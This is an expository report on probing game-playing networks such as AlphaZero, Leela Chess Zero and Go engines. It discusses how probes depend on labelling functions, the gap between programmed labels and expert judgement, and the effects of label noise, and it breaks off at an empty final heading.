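# Probing neural networks for features that no program can label: the limits of automatic labels and the role of domain experts

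## What a probe is and why it needs labels

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the parameters of that arithmetic, and nobody writes down what the intermediate results mean. Probing is one way to find out. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict a property of the input from these intermediate results. If its predictions are accurate on new inputs, the intermediate results carry information about the property.

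Researchers developed the method in the mid-2010s. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) highlights early work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the layers of a network, separately from the network's own training, and called them "probes". Researchers in language processing then used probes to look for grammatical categories and sentence length inside language models. Others have since applied them to game-playing programs and to detecting hidden behaviour in chatbots. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. All of this work depends on inputs for which a person or program has already worked out the right answer.

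### From activations to a fitted probe

Activations are the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In its chess network, each of 20 layers produces 16,384 activations for every position. In this report, x denotes the input and z(x) denotes the list of activations at one chosen layer.

A feature, which many papers call a "concept", is a property of the input that a probe learns to predict. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) treats a feature simply as a function c that takes a chess position and returns a number. For the "bishop pair", c(x) is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other features return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a continuous score.

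A linear probe is then the function

g(z) = w·z + b

where w holds one weight for each activation, w·z means "multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products", and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that g(z(x)) comes as close as possible to c(x), usually by minimising the average squared difference over a set of labelled inputs. For a yes-or-no feature, an extra step squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's score measures how far a given input lies along it.

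Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to link two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. One feature they probed for was the "bridge", a pair of pieces with two open cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can still connect the pieces by filling the other. The researchers built boards to fit the labels. For boards with the feature, they placed the bridge pattern at various spots on an empty board and scattered enemy pieces around it. They then made matching boards without the feature by moving the pattern's pieces to random cells. They built a set of 2,500 boards for each feature, and every label was correct by construction. They ran the boards through the network, recorded the activations at each layer, and fitted one linear probe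 per layer to predict whether the bridge was present.

The next step is to test the probe on boards that weren't used to fit it. This is necessary because a linear probe with 16,384 weights, fitted to a few thousand positions, has more weights than examples and can usually match any labels, even random ones. McGrath and colleagues therefore penalised large weights during fitting and scored each probe on held-out positions. The score may be accuracy or the share of the feature's variation that the probe accounts for. Many studies report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

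### Control tasks

A probe with a good held-out score may still have learned the task by itself, using the activations only to identify its input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. In the real task, a probe predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, a second probe predicted a tag that had been randomly assigned to each word in the vocabulary and stayed the same in every sentence. Because the random tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising words.

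A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the control shows that the neural network could have achieved most of its result by memorising. This is a large part of why researchers prefer linear probes.

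A control has to rule out the particular shortcut a probe might use, so its design varies with the domain. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed its meaning in the game. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning succeed when researchers patch them in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes reported in the main text beat the shuffled control.

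Control tasks test the probe but not whether the labels match the feature the researcher has in mind. If the labels track something slightly different, the probe can still score high on the real task and low on the control task, and the procedure will not reveal the mistake.

### Why the labelling function comes first

Fitting a probe minimises the gap between g(z(x)) and c(x), and testing it measures that gap, so neither is possible without values of c. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes probing as requiring a labelling function, which assigns the feature's value to each input. This function can be a program, a person or another model. The paper adds that obtaining a labelling function may take substantial human effort even for a single feature.

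They also conclude in their review that a probe can find only features that people were already looking for and had defined well enough to produce good data. A Go player may know an idea well and still have no way to produce thousands of labels for it. A network may also compute something useful that no player has ever named, in which case no one will write a labelling function for it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own study, since their probes could cover only the features on their list.

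Some methods partly relax the need for labels. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and co-workers introduced for language models, looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, without labels showing which of the two is true. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it still needs a data set with clear positive and negative cases, so someone has to decide what counts as a statement and its opposite.

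The features that researchers have probed therefore depend partly on which ones they could label. An unlabelled feature produces no result, not even a negative one, so readers can't tell from a long table of successful probes which features were never tested.

### Information present and information used

A high score shows that the activations contain information about the feature in a form that the probe can extract, but not that the network relies on that information to produce its output. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may also detect something that merely tends to accompany the feature.

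Recent work suggests that the information a probe uses can differ widely from the information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines probes that separate truthful from deceptive answers in a fact-checking task. It breaks the model's activations into simpler components and ranks them twice, once by how heavily the probe weights them and once by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the components that the probe relied on had little effect on the choice, although a smaller set mattered for both.

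Another check is to look at the network's behaviour. In Hex, a "dead" cell is one that cannot affect the result whichever player fills it, so playing there wastes a move. Lovering and colleagues could decode dead cells from the network, though less well than other features, yet at the end of training the program still played in dead cells in 25% of their tests. They suspect this is because a wasted move makes no difference when the outcome is already settled. They did not test whether errors in recognising dead cells cause errors in play.

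A more direct test removes the information and watches what happens. In amnesic probing, researchers replace the activations z with

z − ((z·w)/(w·w)) w

which deletes everything along the probe's direction w, and then measure whether the network's behaviour changes. If performance drops, the deleted information probably mattered. If it does not, the network may simply hold a second copy elsewhere. Either way the test starts from w, and w came from the labels, so a causal test of this kind is no less dependent on the labelling function than the probe was.

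Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the network may encode the feature in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones across several languages. For some purposes, though, it only matters whether the feature is present. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety filter, which needs to raise an alarm when a warning sign appears in the activations, whatever the mechanism behind it.

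### Two meanings of "decidable"

Because a probe needs labels first, it matters whether a program can supply them. In this report, a feature is automatically decidable if a program can compute its value for any input with little computation and no human judgement. Logicians use "decidable" in a much weaker sense, in which a question is decidable if some program would answer it correctly for every input after a finite number of steps, however large that number is.

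The feature "White can force a win" is decidable in the logician's sense but not in practice. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a program could in principle work backwards from every possible checkmate until it had settled the question for every position. But there are too many positions for any program to do this with a practical amount of computation. Chess engines return an estimate instead, so a probe trained on their verdicts is a probe for that estimate.

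The difficulty of labeling can also depend on which inputs need labels. Lovering and colleagues observe that working out whether a Hex cell is dead is difficult in general, but easy for certain known patterns. They built their boards around those patterns, which gave them correct labels with little effort. The same method would not work for labeling the boards that come up in ordinary games.

McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 training positions per feature. A program that takes a second per position would label them in about 28 hours. An expert who takes a minute per position would need nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, for one feature. There is no exact cutoff for how fast labeling must be to be practical, but most features are clearly quick enough to label or clearly too slow.

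### Four examples, from exact to disputed

The bishop pair is among the easiest features to label. A few lines of code can detect it from the board without error, and no chess player would dispute the result.

King safety is also easy to label automatically, but only approximately. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, has a hand-written formula that scores how exposed each king is in any position almost instantly. The score is a proxy for the richer judgement that strong players make. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that treating Stockfish's scores as the truth is an arbitrary choice, since another engine, another version of Stockfish, or a grandmaster would score positions differently.

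Experts also recognise and use some features that they have not reduced to a program that takes little compute. In Go, a move is sente if the opponent has to answer it immediately or suffer a substantial loss, so that the player who made it keeps the initiative. This definition is clear enough in words, but applying it means weighing the local threat against everything else on the board. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, wrote rules for several simpler Go patterns but did not attempt one for sente, and call such rules "essentially impossible for many game concepts".

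That verdict now needs some qualification. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) used simple rules and searches by the Go engine KataGo to automatically pick out positions in which a threat to capture stones either does or does not carry sente. They counted a threat as lacking sente only if the opponent would do at least four points better by playing elsewhere than by saving the threatened stones. This works because they kept only clear-cut cases of one type of move. Borderline positions, and sente that does not come from a capturing threat, still need a strong player's judgment. Even so, a feature's place on the scale can change, because better engines can make it easier to label.

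Even experts disagree about some features. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, sent a booklet of AI-generated chess puzzles to three noted chess authors and asked them to choose their favourites. The three rarely agreed on which puzzles were most compelling, though they all admired one that begins by giving up both rooks. They might have agreed more often if they had rated every puzzle for beauty on a fixed scale, which is closer to labelling than choosing favourites is. But their stated standards also differed. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, wanted positions that could arise from reasonable play, while Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess composition, wanted above all a surprising key move. Anyone fitting a probe for "beautiful puzzle" would first have to decide whose c(x) to use.

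## The case for probing only what a program can label

Chess authors rarely agree on the best puzzle, so they can't give a probe consistent labels for beauty. One response is to probe only for features that a program can label. Many studies of game-playing networks follow this policy without arguing for it. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) come close to stating it in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, where they write that a feature should ideally "be defined programmatically", so that software can pick examples out of a large store of positions. They also warn that this may be difficult for large and complex problems.

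### What programmed labels make possible

A program gives the same position the same label every time, and other researchers can use it to probe a different network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) did this in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* to check the AlphaZero results. AlphaZero is not publicly available, so they probed Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by the same method. Eight short functions supplied the labels, such as whether checkmate is available or whether a player has two pawns on one file, and random labels served as a control. Across 12 stages of training, the scores closely resembled those from AlphaZero. Researchers can also use these exact labels to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that look for directions in the activations without using labels.

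A program can also produce a practically unlimited number of labels. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained networks on 4×5 and 6×6 boards, for which no archive of human games exists. They had the networks play one another, ran the labelling code on a sample of the positions, and collected 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples for each of four features.

A program's ability to label many positions matters most for rare features. If one position in a thousand has the feature, a probe can reach 99.9% accuracy on a random sample by always predicting "no". Researchers therefore balance the sample so that half of it is positive. Finding 25,000 positive examples at that rate means screening 25 million positions, which only a program can realistically do.

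Large test sets also let researchers detect small differences between layers. If a probe correctly classifies a share p of n independent test positions, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is about 0.2 percentage points for 30,000 positions and 2.6 points for 240. Researchers can reuse an expert's labels at every layer and training checkpoint, as they can a program's, but with a few hundred labels they could only trust large changes from one layer to the next.

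In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) had strong players annotate 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. That is a realistic number for expert work, and it gave 40 positions for each of six strategic features, such as a knight outpost. For all six, logistic probes fitted to ordinary chess positions did better on Chess960 than those fitted to Chess960 itself. The researchers suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. Another possible explanation is that 240 positions were too few to fit a probe on 1,024-dimensional activations. With a program to label more positions, the researchers could have tested which explanation was right.

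### The AlphaZero study

McGrath and colleagues produced the founding example of this approach. They wanted to know whether AlphaZero's network encoded ideas that human players use, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

They took some of their features from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, which evaluates a position by adding separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and several other things. Most of these scores compare White with Black and depend on the phase of the game. The researchers then wrote 116 functions of their own for more specific features, including forks, pins, contested files and many details of pawn structure.

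They drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, computed the features and AlphaZero's activations for every position, and removed duplicates. Each numerical feature had 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no features, they balanced the positive and negative examples, which left fewer positions for rare features, but even the smallest training set had 50,363.

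They fitted a linear probe to each layer by minimising

average of (g(z(x)) − c(x))² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on the size of the weights. This penalty pushes most weights to zero, so each probe uses only a small part of the layer. For numerical features, they scored the probe on the test positions by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

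A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no features, the score is 2 × accuracy − 1, so random guessing also scores 0.

One control fitted the same kind of probe to the network's raw input, to show how much the layers add. Piece counts, for instance, are easy to read from the input, so a high score for them is little evidence of what the network computes. The other control replaced the feature with random numbers.

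The labels depend only on the position, so the researchers used one set for all 20 layers and every saved training checkpoint. The 116 custom features alone required 2,320 probes per checkpoint. They plotted the results as grids showing where in the network and when in training each feature becomes readable.

The most striking score was for Stockfish's total evaluation, which combines all its separate evaluation terms. Scores for this feature were very low early in training and began to climb only after 16,000 of the million steps. After 64,000 steps, probes from about the tenth layer onwards reached an r² above 0.75. Many other features started to improve at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run produced similar results.

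The grids also showed patterns across layers that a probe on a single layer would have missed. Scores for threats and for the difference in piece counts peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. The later layers may have discarded this information or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. By contrast, accuracy on whether a player threatens checkmate rose throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead, even without the search that AlphaZero uses in play.

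Some features scored close to zero at every layer, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. The researchers suspect that the penalty is partly responsible, because a board has many pawns and information about them may be spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use.

### Why chess was unusual

McGrath and colleagues could test so many concepts because engine designers had already turned many of chess players' ideas into code. An engine scores millions of positions as it searches, so this code had to be fast and reasonably accurate, as a labelling function must be. The scores still contain the designers' judgements about how much each factor matters, but no one had to collect those judgements from experts again.

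Few other fields have a comparable stock of code, and in chess it has stopped growing. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, removed the engine's hand-written evaluation and now uses only neural networks to evaluate positions. Researchers can still run older versions to get labels, but engine designers have less reason to improve them. The developers still write chess knowledge into the program, and in Stockfish 18 they added network inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. This makes the raw-input control more important, since a probe for threats could now succeed just by using those inputs.

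### Boards made to order

A program can also create the positions it labels, as Lovering and colleagues did for their nine Hex features. This let them vary a pattern's role in the game. In one version, a bridge stands apart from the edges and is useful only in the long term. In the other, their code connects the bridge to both edges, so the player can use it to win at once. Probes detected the long-term versions best in the middle layers and the short-term versions best in the final ones. The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Short-term patterns may feed directly into the choice of move, or recognising them may take information from the whole board, which needs more layers.

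Lovering and colleagues also built 100 boards for each pattern to test the program's behaviour. For most patterns, the program could win only by using the pattern correctly. Over 21 checkpoints, performance on these boards started to improve before probe accuracy did. AlphaZero-style programs combine a network with a search through possible moves, and the network is trained to match the moves the search chooses. Lovering and colleagues therefore think the search finds the patterns first and the network learns them later. The order of the improvements fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

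Boards made this way may never occur in real play. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, avoided part of this problem by starting from human games and editing them. Litman studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes their Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) as an input. A few rules in Python picked out moves in which a piece attacks the king and queen at once from a defended square. Litman chose this narrow definition of a fork partly because it is unambiguous.

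Litman studied the network without fitting probes, by switching off each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measuring how much the score of the forking move changed. Attention heads are the components that carry information between squares. Doing this for 500 forks at 19 rating levels takes about 1.2 million measurements for each type of piece. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece.

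To see which part of a fork was responsible for the shift, Litman edited the boards. Moving the enemy king to a nearby safe square left the knight attacking only the queen, and similar edits left only the check. The shift was 0.86 layers for the full knight fork, 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone. The network's best alternative moves in the same positions shifted by about 0.3 layers, so most of the extra shift appeared only when both attacks were present. Rules that recognise each part of a fork make this comparison possible across hundreds of positions.

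### Removing a feature to measure its worth

A high probe score doesn't show how much a feature helps the network play. To measure that, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, retrained Stockfish 15.1's evaluation network without any examples of the feature, separately for each of six features. Their training code checked each position, discarded it if the feature was present, and kept drawing until it had filled a batch of 16,384. Each handicapped engine then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data.

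| Feature withheld from training | Win rate against the full engine | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 |

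The researchers designed the last feature to be irrelevant, and its loss was indistinguishable from zero. The ranking of the others broadly matches what chess books teach.

They then probed the full engine for the same six features, using a million positions from the online chess site Lichess. Across the six features, the correlation between probe accuracy and Elo loss was 0.69 for a linear probe, 0.68 for a set of decision trees and 0.73 for a small neural network. Pálsson (2024), whose doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* includes this work, calls the relationship only moderate. For example, probe accuracies for the bishop pair and the knight pair were almost identical, but withholding the bishop pair lowered the engine's Elo rating about twice as much.

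A better measure was the drop in probe accuracy from the full engine to each handicapped one. It correlated with Elo loss at 0.83 for the linear probe, 0.87 for the trees and 0.92 for the neural network. Subtracting the accuracy of an untrained network, a baseline other researchers had recommended, didn't help.

Six features are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By the standard approximation, the 95% range for a correlation of 0.69 among six cases is about −0.3 to 0.96, so the linear probe's result is compatible with no relationship. For 0.92, the range is about 0.4 to 0.99. The comparison between bishops and knights is firmer evidence that accuracy does not always match importance, because it rests on thousands of games.

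The removal test also has limits as a measure of importance. Discarding positions with a feature removes whatever else those positions had in common, and Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that this could harm an engine in unintended ways. They chose features uncommon enough to remove without losing much data, and lost just under 14% in the worst case. They also looked for unexpected side effects. The engine trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, as one would expect, while the engine trained without the queen feature valued a queen at about half a pawn less.

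Programmed labels make this test easy because every position needs a label before the network can train on it. For a feature like sente in Go, researchers would first need a program that recognises it, or a model that imitates an expert's labels well enough to filter the training data.

Exact labels also let the researchers test the probes. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. By the end it did so almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers had to contain information such as whether White has a queen. Yet the linear probe's accuracy on those numbers fell as training went on, while the neural-network probe followed the true trend more closely. A low linear score on a feature that a program labels can't be due to bad labels, but it may mean only that the network has packed the information too tightly for a linear probe to read. The same doubt applies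 to Hammersborg and Strümke's network for the 4×5 board, which encoded being in check only weakly even though it played almost perfectly.

### What an unlabelled feature does to an explanation

The main cost of the policy appears when researchers use their labelled features to explain what a network does. Besides probing AlphaZero's layers, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its evaluation of a position, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Their model was

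predicted evaluation = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + constant)

where each c is a labelled feature, each w is its weight, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The weights are meant to show how much each feature contributes to the evaluation. Using only differences in piece counts, the researchers found that the weights settled near the textbook values of the pieces after 128,000 training steps. They then used six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000.

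Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, found a similar order in games between different checkpoints, which he studied before seeing these results. In his view, the program handled material well by 32,000 steps, and the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety.

That agreement is reassuring about the order in which the program learned. The sizes of the weights are less secure, because they depend on which features are in the model. Suppose a network's evaluation is exactly

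v = a·x + b·u

where x is a feature with labels, u is one without, and a and b are their true weights. A researcher who has only x fits a straight line to v by least squares. The slope of that line is cov(x, v)/var(x), where cov measures how far two quantities vary together and var how far one varies by itself. Substituting the formula for v gives

slope = a + b·cov(x, u)/var(x)

The ratio cov(x, u)/var(x) is how much u tends to rise when x rises by one. If a is 1, b is 2 and the ratio is 0.5, the slope is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so x appears to matter twice as much as it does. If the ratio is −0.5, the slope is 0 and x appears not to matter.

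In chess, x might be a lead in material and u the strength of an attack on the king. If players with more material also tend to have stronger attacks, a model that omits the attack will attribute its effect to material. The formula is exact only for a least-squares line. McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute errors and used the tanh function, so any distortion would differ in size, but the effects of unlabelled features could still be attributed to their labelled ones. The problem disappears if x and u are uncorrelated, but checking this requires labels for u.

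Defenders of programmed labels can reply that the model's error on new positions shows how much is missing. In the example, let x and u each have a variance of 1. The variance of v is then 1² + 2² + 2 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 7, and the fitted line accounts for 2² = 4 of it. The r² is therefore 4/7, or about 0.57, so the researcher can see that 43% of the variation in the network's evaluation is unexplained.

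But the error does not show what is missing. Another network, whose evaluation is 2x plus something unrelated to x with a variance of 3, would give the same slope and the same r², although its true weight for x is 2 instead of 1. Even a very small error doesn't guarantee correct weights. If u always equalled x in the first network's data, the line would fit perfectly with a slope of 3, three times the true weight. Someone can separate two features that usually occur together by editing boards, as Litman did with the check and the attack on the queen, but only if they know about both features.

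In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) used Stockfish's hand-written features to predict the evaluations of the neural network that was replacing them. The best linear combination of these features accounted for less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations across 100,000 positions.

Identifying the rest requires a different method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks Leela Chess Zero's computation into simpler components instead of starting from a list of features. Pálsson and Björnsson examined by hand positions in which the old code and the network gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The network was generally better at judging threats that take several moves to carry out, such as mating attacks and pawns about to promote. It also assessed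 attacks on the king more realistically, while the old code often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen. King safety was already one of the labelled features, but the programmed version corresponded poorly to what the network had learned.

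## Where programmed definitions depart from what experts mean

A probe trained on Stockfish's king-safety score learns a feature that differs partly from what experts mean by king safety. To see how much such a mismatch matters, researchers can label the same feature in two ways and compare the results, as Tomlin and colleagues did for three features of Go.

### One board, two sets of labels

The human labels came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer scheme that ran from 1994 to 2016. Members sent in their games, and stronger players commented on them move by move. Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 games on the full 19×19 board and their 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. They picked the 30 most common Go terms in the comments, such as "wall", "eye", "sente" and "influence". They labelled a position positive for a term if its comment contained that term.

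They also wrote rules to detect four features on the board itself. A wall is a line of four or more adjacent stones of one colour. An eye is a group of empty points that stones of one colour completely surround. A cut is a move that stops the opponent from joining two groups on the next turn, and a ladder is a chase that can run across the whole board. The researchers acknowledge that the rules have gaps. For example, the eye rule misses any eye that contains dead enemy stones, which are still on the board but cannot escape capture. They wrote no rule for influence or sente.

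They then probed two Go networks. One had learned to imitate human moves and played at the level of a solid amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaZero was. For each feature, they fitted a linear probe to every layer and reported the AUC for the best layer.

| Labels | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
|---|---|---|
| Four rule-based features (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
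| Thirty keywords (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "pincer" | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "influence" | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| "wall" | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "cut" | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "sente" | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Walls, eyes and cuts have both kinds of label, and their keyword scores average 0.67 and 0.71, almost the same as for all 30 terms. The networks and the type of probe were the same for both kinds of label, so the gap for these three features must come from the labels. The averages alone therefore don't show that the networks encode simple shapes well and richer ideas poorly.

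Tomlin and colleagues say that comments make poor labels because annotators often mention things that did not happen in the game and often leave out things that both players can already see. Some words are also ambiguous. "Me" is a Japanese term for an eye, but in an English comment it is usually a pronoun, and its scores were only 0.60 and 0.62.

A high score for a word can also be misleading. The researchers included 60 ordinary words as controls, and one of them, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms. They suggest that the word tends to appear alongside particular Go concepts.

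### How far wrong labels can lower a score

A short calculation shows how much of the gap labelling mistakes could explain. Suppose that a share p of the positions labelled positive lack the feature and a share q of those labelled negative have it. Suppose also that the mistakes are unrelated to the activations, both among positions that have the feature and among those that lack it. Let A be the AUC the probe would get with correct labels.

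To work out the observed AUC, take one random position labelled positive and one labelled negative. There are three cases:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The position labelled positive then scores higher with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability pq. The chance is then 1 − A.
- One label is wrong. Both positions then truly have the feature or both truly lack it, so the chance is 0.5.

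Adding these up and simplifying gives

observed AUC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − p − q)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves an equivalent formula. If A is 0.95, p is 0.30 and q is 0.25, the observed AUC is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.70. These error rates are illustrative, not estimates for the Go data, but they show that a network could encode a feature very well and still score no higher than the average Go keyword.

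The shares p and q depend on how common the feature is, and keyword labels become much less reliable when annotators leave a common feature unmentioned. Suppose that 90% of positions contain an eye, and that annotators mention eyes in a random 5% of those positions and never elsewhere. Every positive label is then correct, so p is 0. But 95.5% of all positions have a negative label, and about 90% of those contain an eye, so q is about 0.90. A probe with a true AUC of 0.95 would have a measured AUC of about 0.55.

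The formula covers only how wrong labels affect the score of a given probe, but they also make it harder to fit a good probe. Menon and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far a fitted model can fall short of the best possible AUC, and labeling mistakes multiply this bound by 1/(1 − p − q), or about 2.2 in the first example.

### Why the peaks matter

The formula also implies that, as long as p + q is less than 1, a probe that is better on the true labels is also better on the noisy ones. Random mistakes therefore lower the score at every layer, but they should not change which layer is best, apart from chance variation.

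In the Go study, though, probes for rule-based features performed best in the early layers of both networks, while probes for most keywords performed best in the middle or later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that comments describe abstract patterns that rules cannot easily capture. They also attribute most of the gap in AUC to noise in the comments. Although random noise could explain the low scores for keywords, it could not explain why their probes performed best in later layers.

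Part of the difference may come from the 27 keywords that have no matching rule, since several of them, such as "sente", are abstract. It may also arise because annotators mention a wall only when it matters, in which case the keyword labels a different feature, something like "a wall worth discussing". Finding four stones in a line takes very little computation, but judging whether they affect the game requires information from the rest of the board. The keyword may be closer than the rule to what strong players care about, even though the keyword's AUC is much lower.

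### When the mistakes follow a pattern

The formula no longer applies if annotators choose what to mention in this way. If they mention a feature mainly in striking cases, and the probe also scores those cases highest, the observed AUC will be higher than the formula predicts. If they skip the obvious cases and discuss only doubtful ones, it will be lower. The comments alone don't show which is happening, so estimating how many labels are wrong isn't enough to recover the true AUC from the observed one.

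Medical researchers have studied this problem in more detail, because the labels for most large collections of chest X-rays come from the written reports. In *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021), five radiologists labelled the images from 500 X-ray studies by majority vote. Another radiologist labelled the same studies from only the summary section of each report. The researchers compared the two sets of labels using the F1 score, which is 1 if both sets mark exactly the same cases as positive and 0 if they have no positive cases in common. The score averaged between 0.47 and 0.56 across eight labels, depending on how the researchers treated uncertain reports.

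Some of the disagreement arose because the two tasks had different instructions, but some reflected how doctors write reports. In 101 of the 500 studies, the image showed an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. Patients in intensive care have many X-rays in a row, and their reports often leave out an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. For fluid around the lungs, the most common disagreement was a positive report label and a negative image label. This happened in 65 studies, partly because the report's author had seen earlier X-rays and was noting what remained.

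These mistakes depend on the patient's situation, which may be visible in the image. Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that breathing tubes and chest drains often appear in X-rays from intensive care. A probe trained on report labels could therefore learn to treat a breathing tube as evidence against an enlarged heart, and it would still do well on a test set with the same kind of labels.

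Rafferty and Rajan also describe a simpler failure. A doctor had ordered an X-ray to check for pneumonia, and the report concluded that there was no sign of it. But the program that extracted the labels marked the image as positive for pneumonia.

### Engine scores that mix fact and judgement

Chess engines avoid the problems of free text, but many of their scores contain judgements. Stockfish's "threats" score depends on which threats exist, which is mostly a matter of fact, and on a judgement of how much each one is worth. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's activations predicted this score relatively poorly. The network may not compute some of the threats, or it may compute them but give them different values.

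A made-up example shows how misleading a probe's r² can be in choosing between these two explanations. Suppose there are two kinds of threat, whose strengths a and b vary independently with equal variance, and the engine's score is 2a + b. One network combines the threats into a single number with the weights reversed, a + 2b, and the best probe on that number has an r² of 0.64. A second network represents only a and contains no information about b, yet the best probe on it has a higher r², 0.80.

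This can happen only if the first network has already combined the threats. If a layer still represents a and b separately, a linear probe can weight them as the engine does and match the engine's score exactly. A difference in values is therefore more likely to lower the probe's score in later layers, where the network is closer to producing its own evaluation.

McGrath and colleagues addressed the ambiguity by probing for narrower features that depend less on judgement. Probes could accurately predict threats of checkmate and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, so the network computes at least some threats. They concluded that the network may value threats differently from Stockfish, or that the penalty on the probes' weights may be partly responsible, as with pawns.

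A different response is to make a weaker claim. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes the moves that each layer of a chess network favours and measures how they would change Stockfish 8's scores. It treats those scores as interpretable functions of the position rather than authoritative evaluations, so it doesn't matter that newer engines are stronger. This is reasonable as long as the conclusion is about Stockfish's scores. A finding that late layers favour moves with a higher king-safety score is valid even if the formula is crude. To conclude that those moves make the king safer, someone would have to check the formula against expert judgement.

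### The positions a probe gets most wrong

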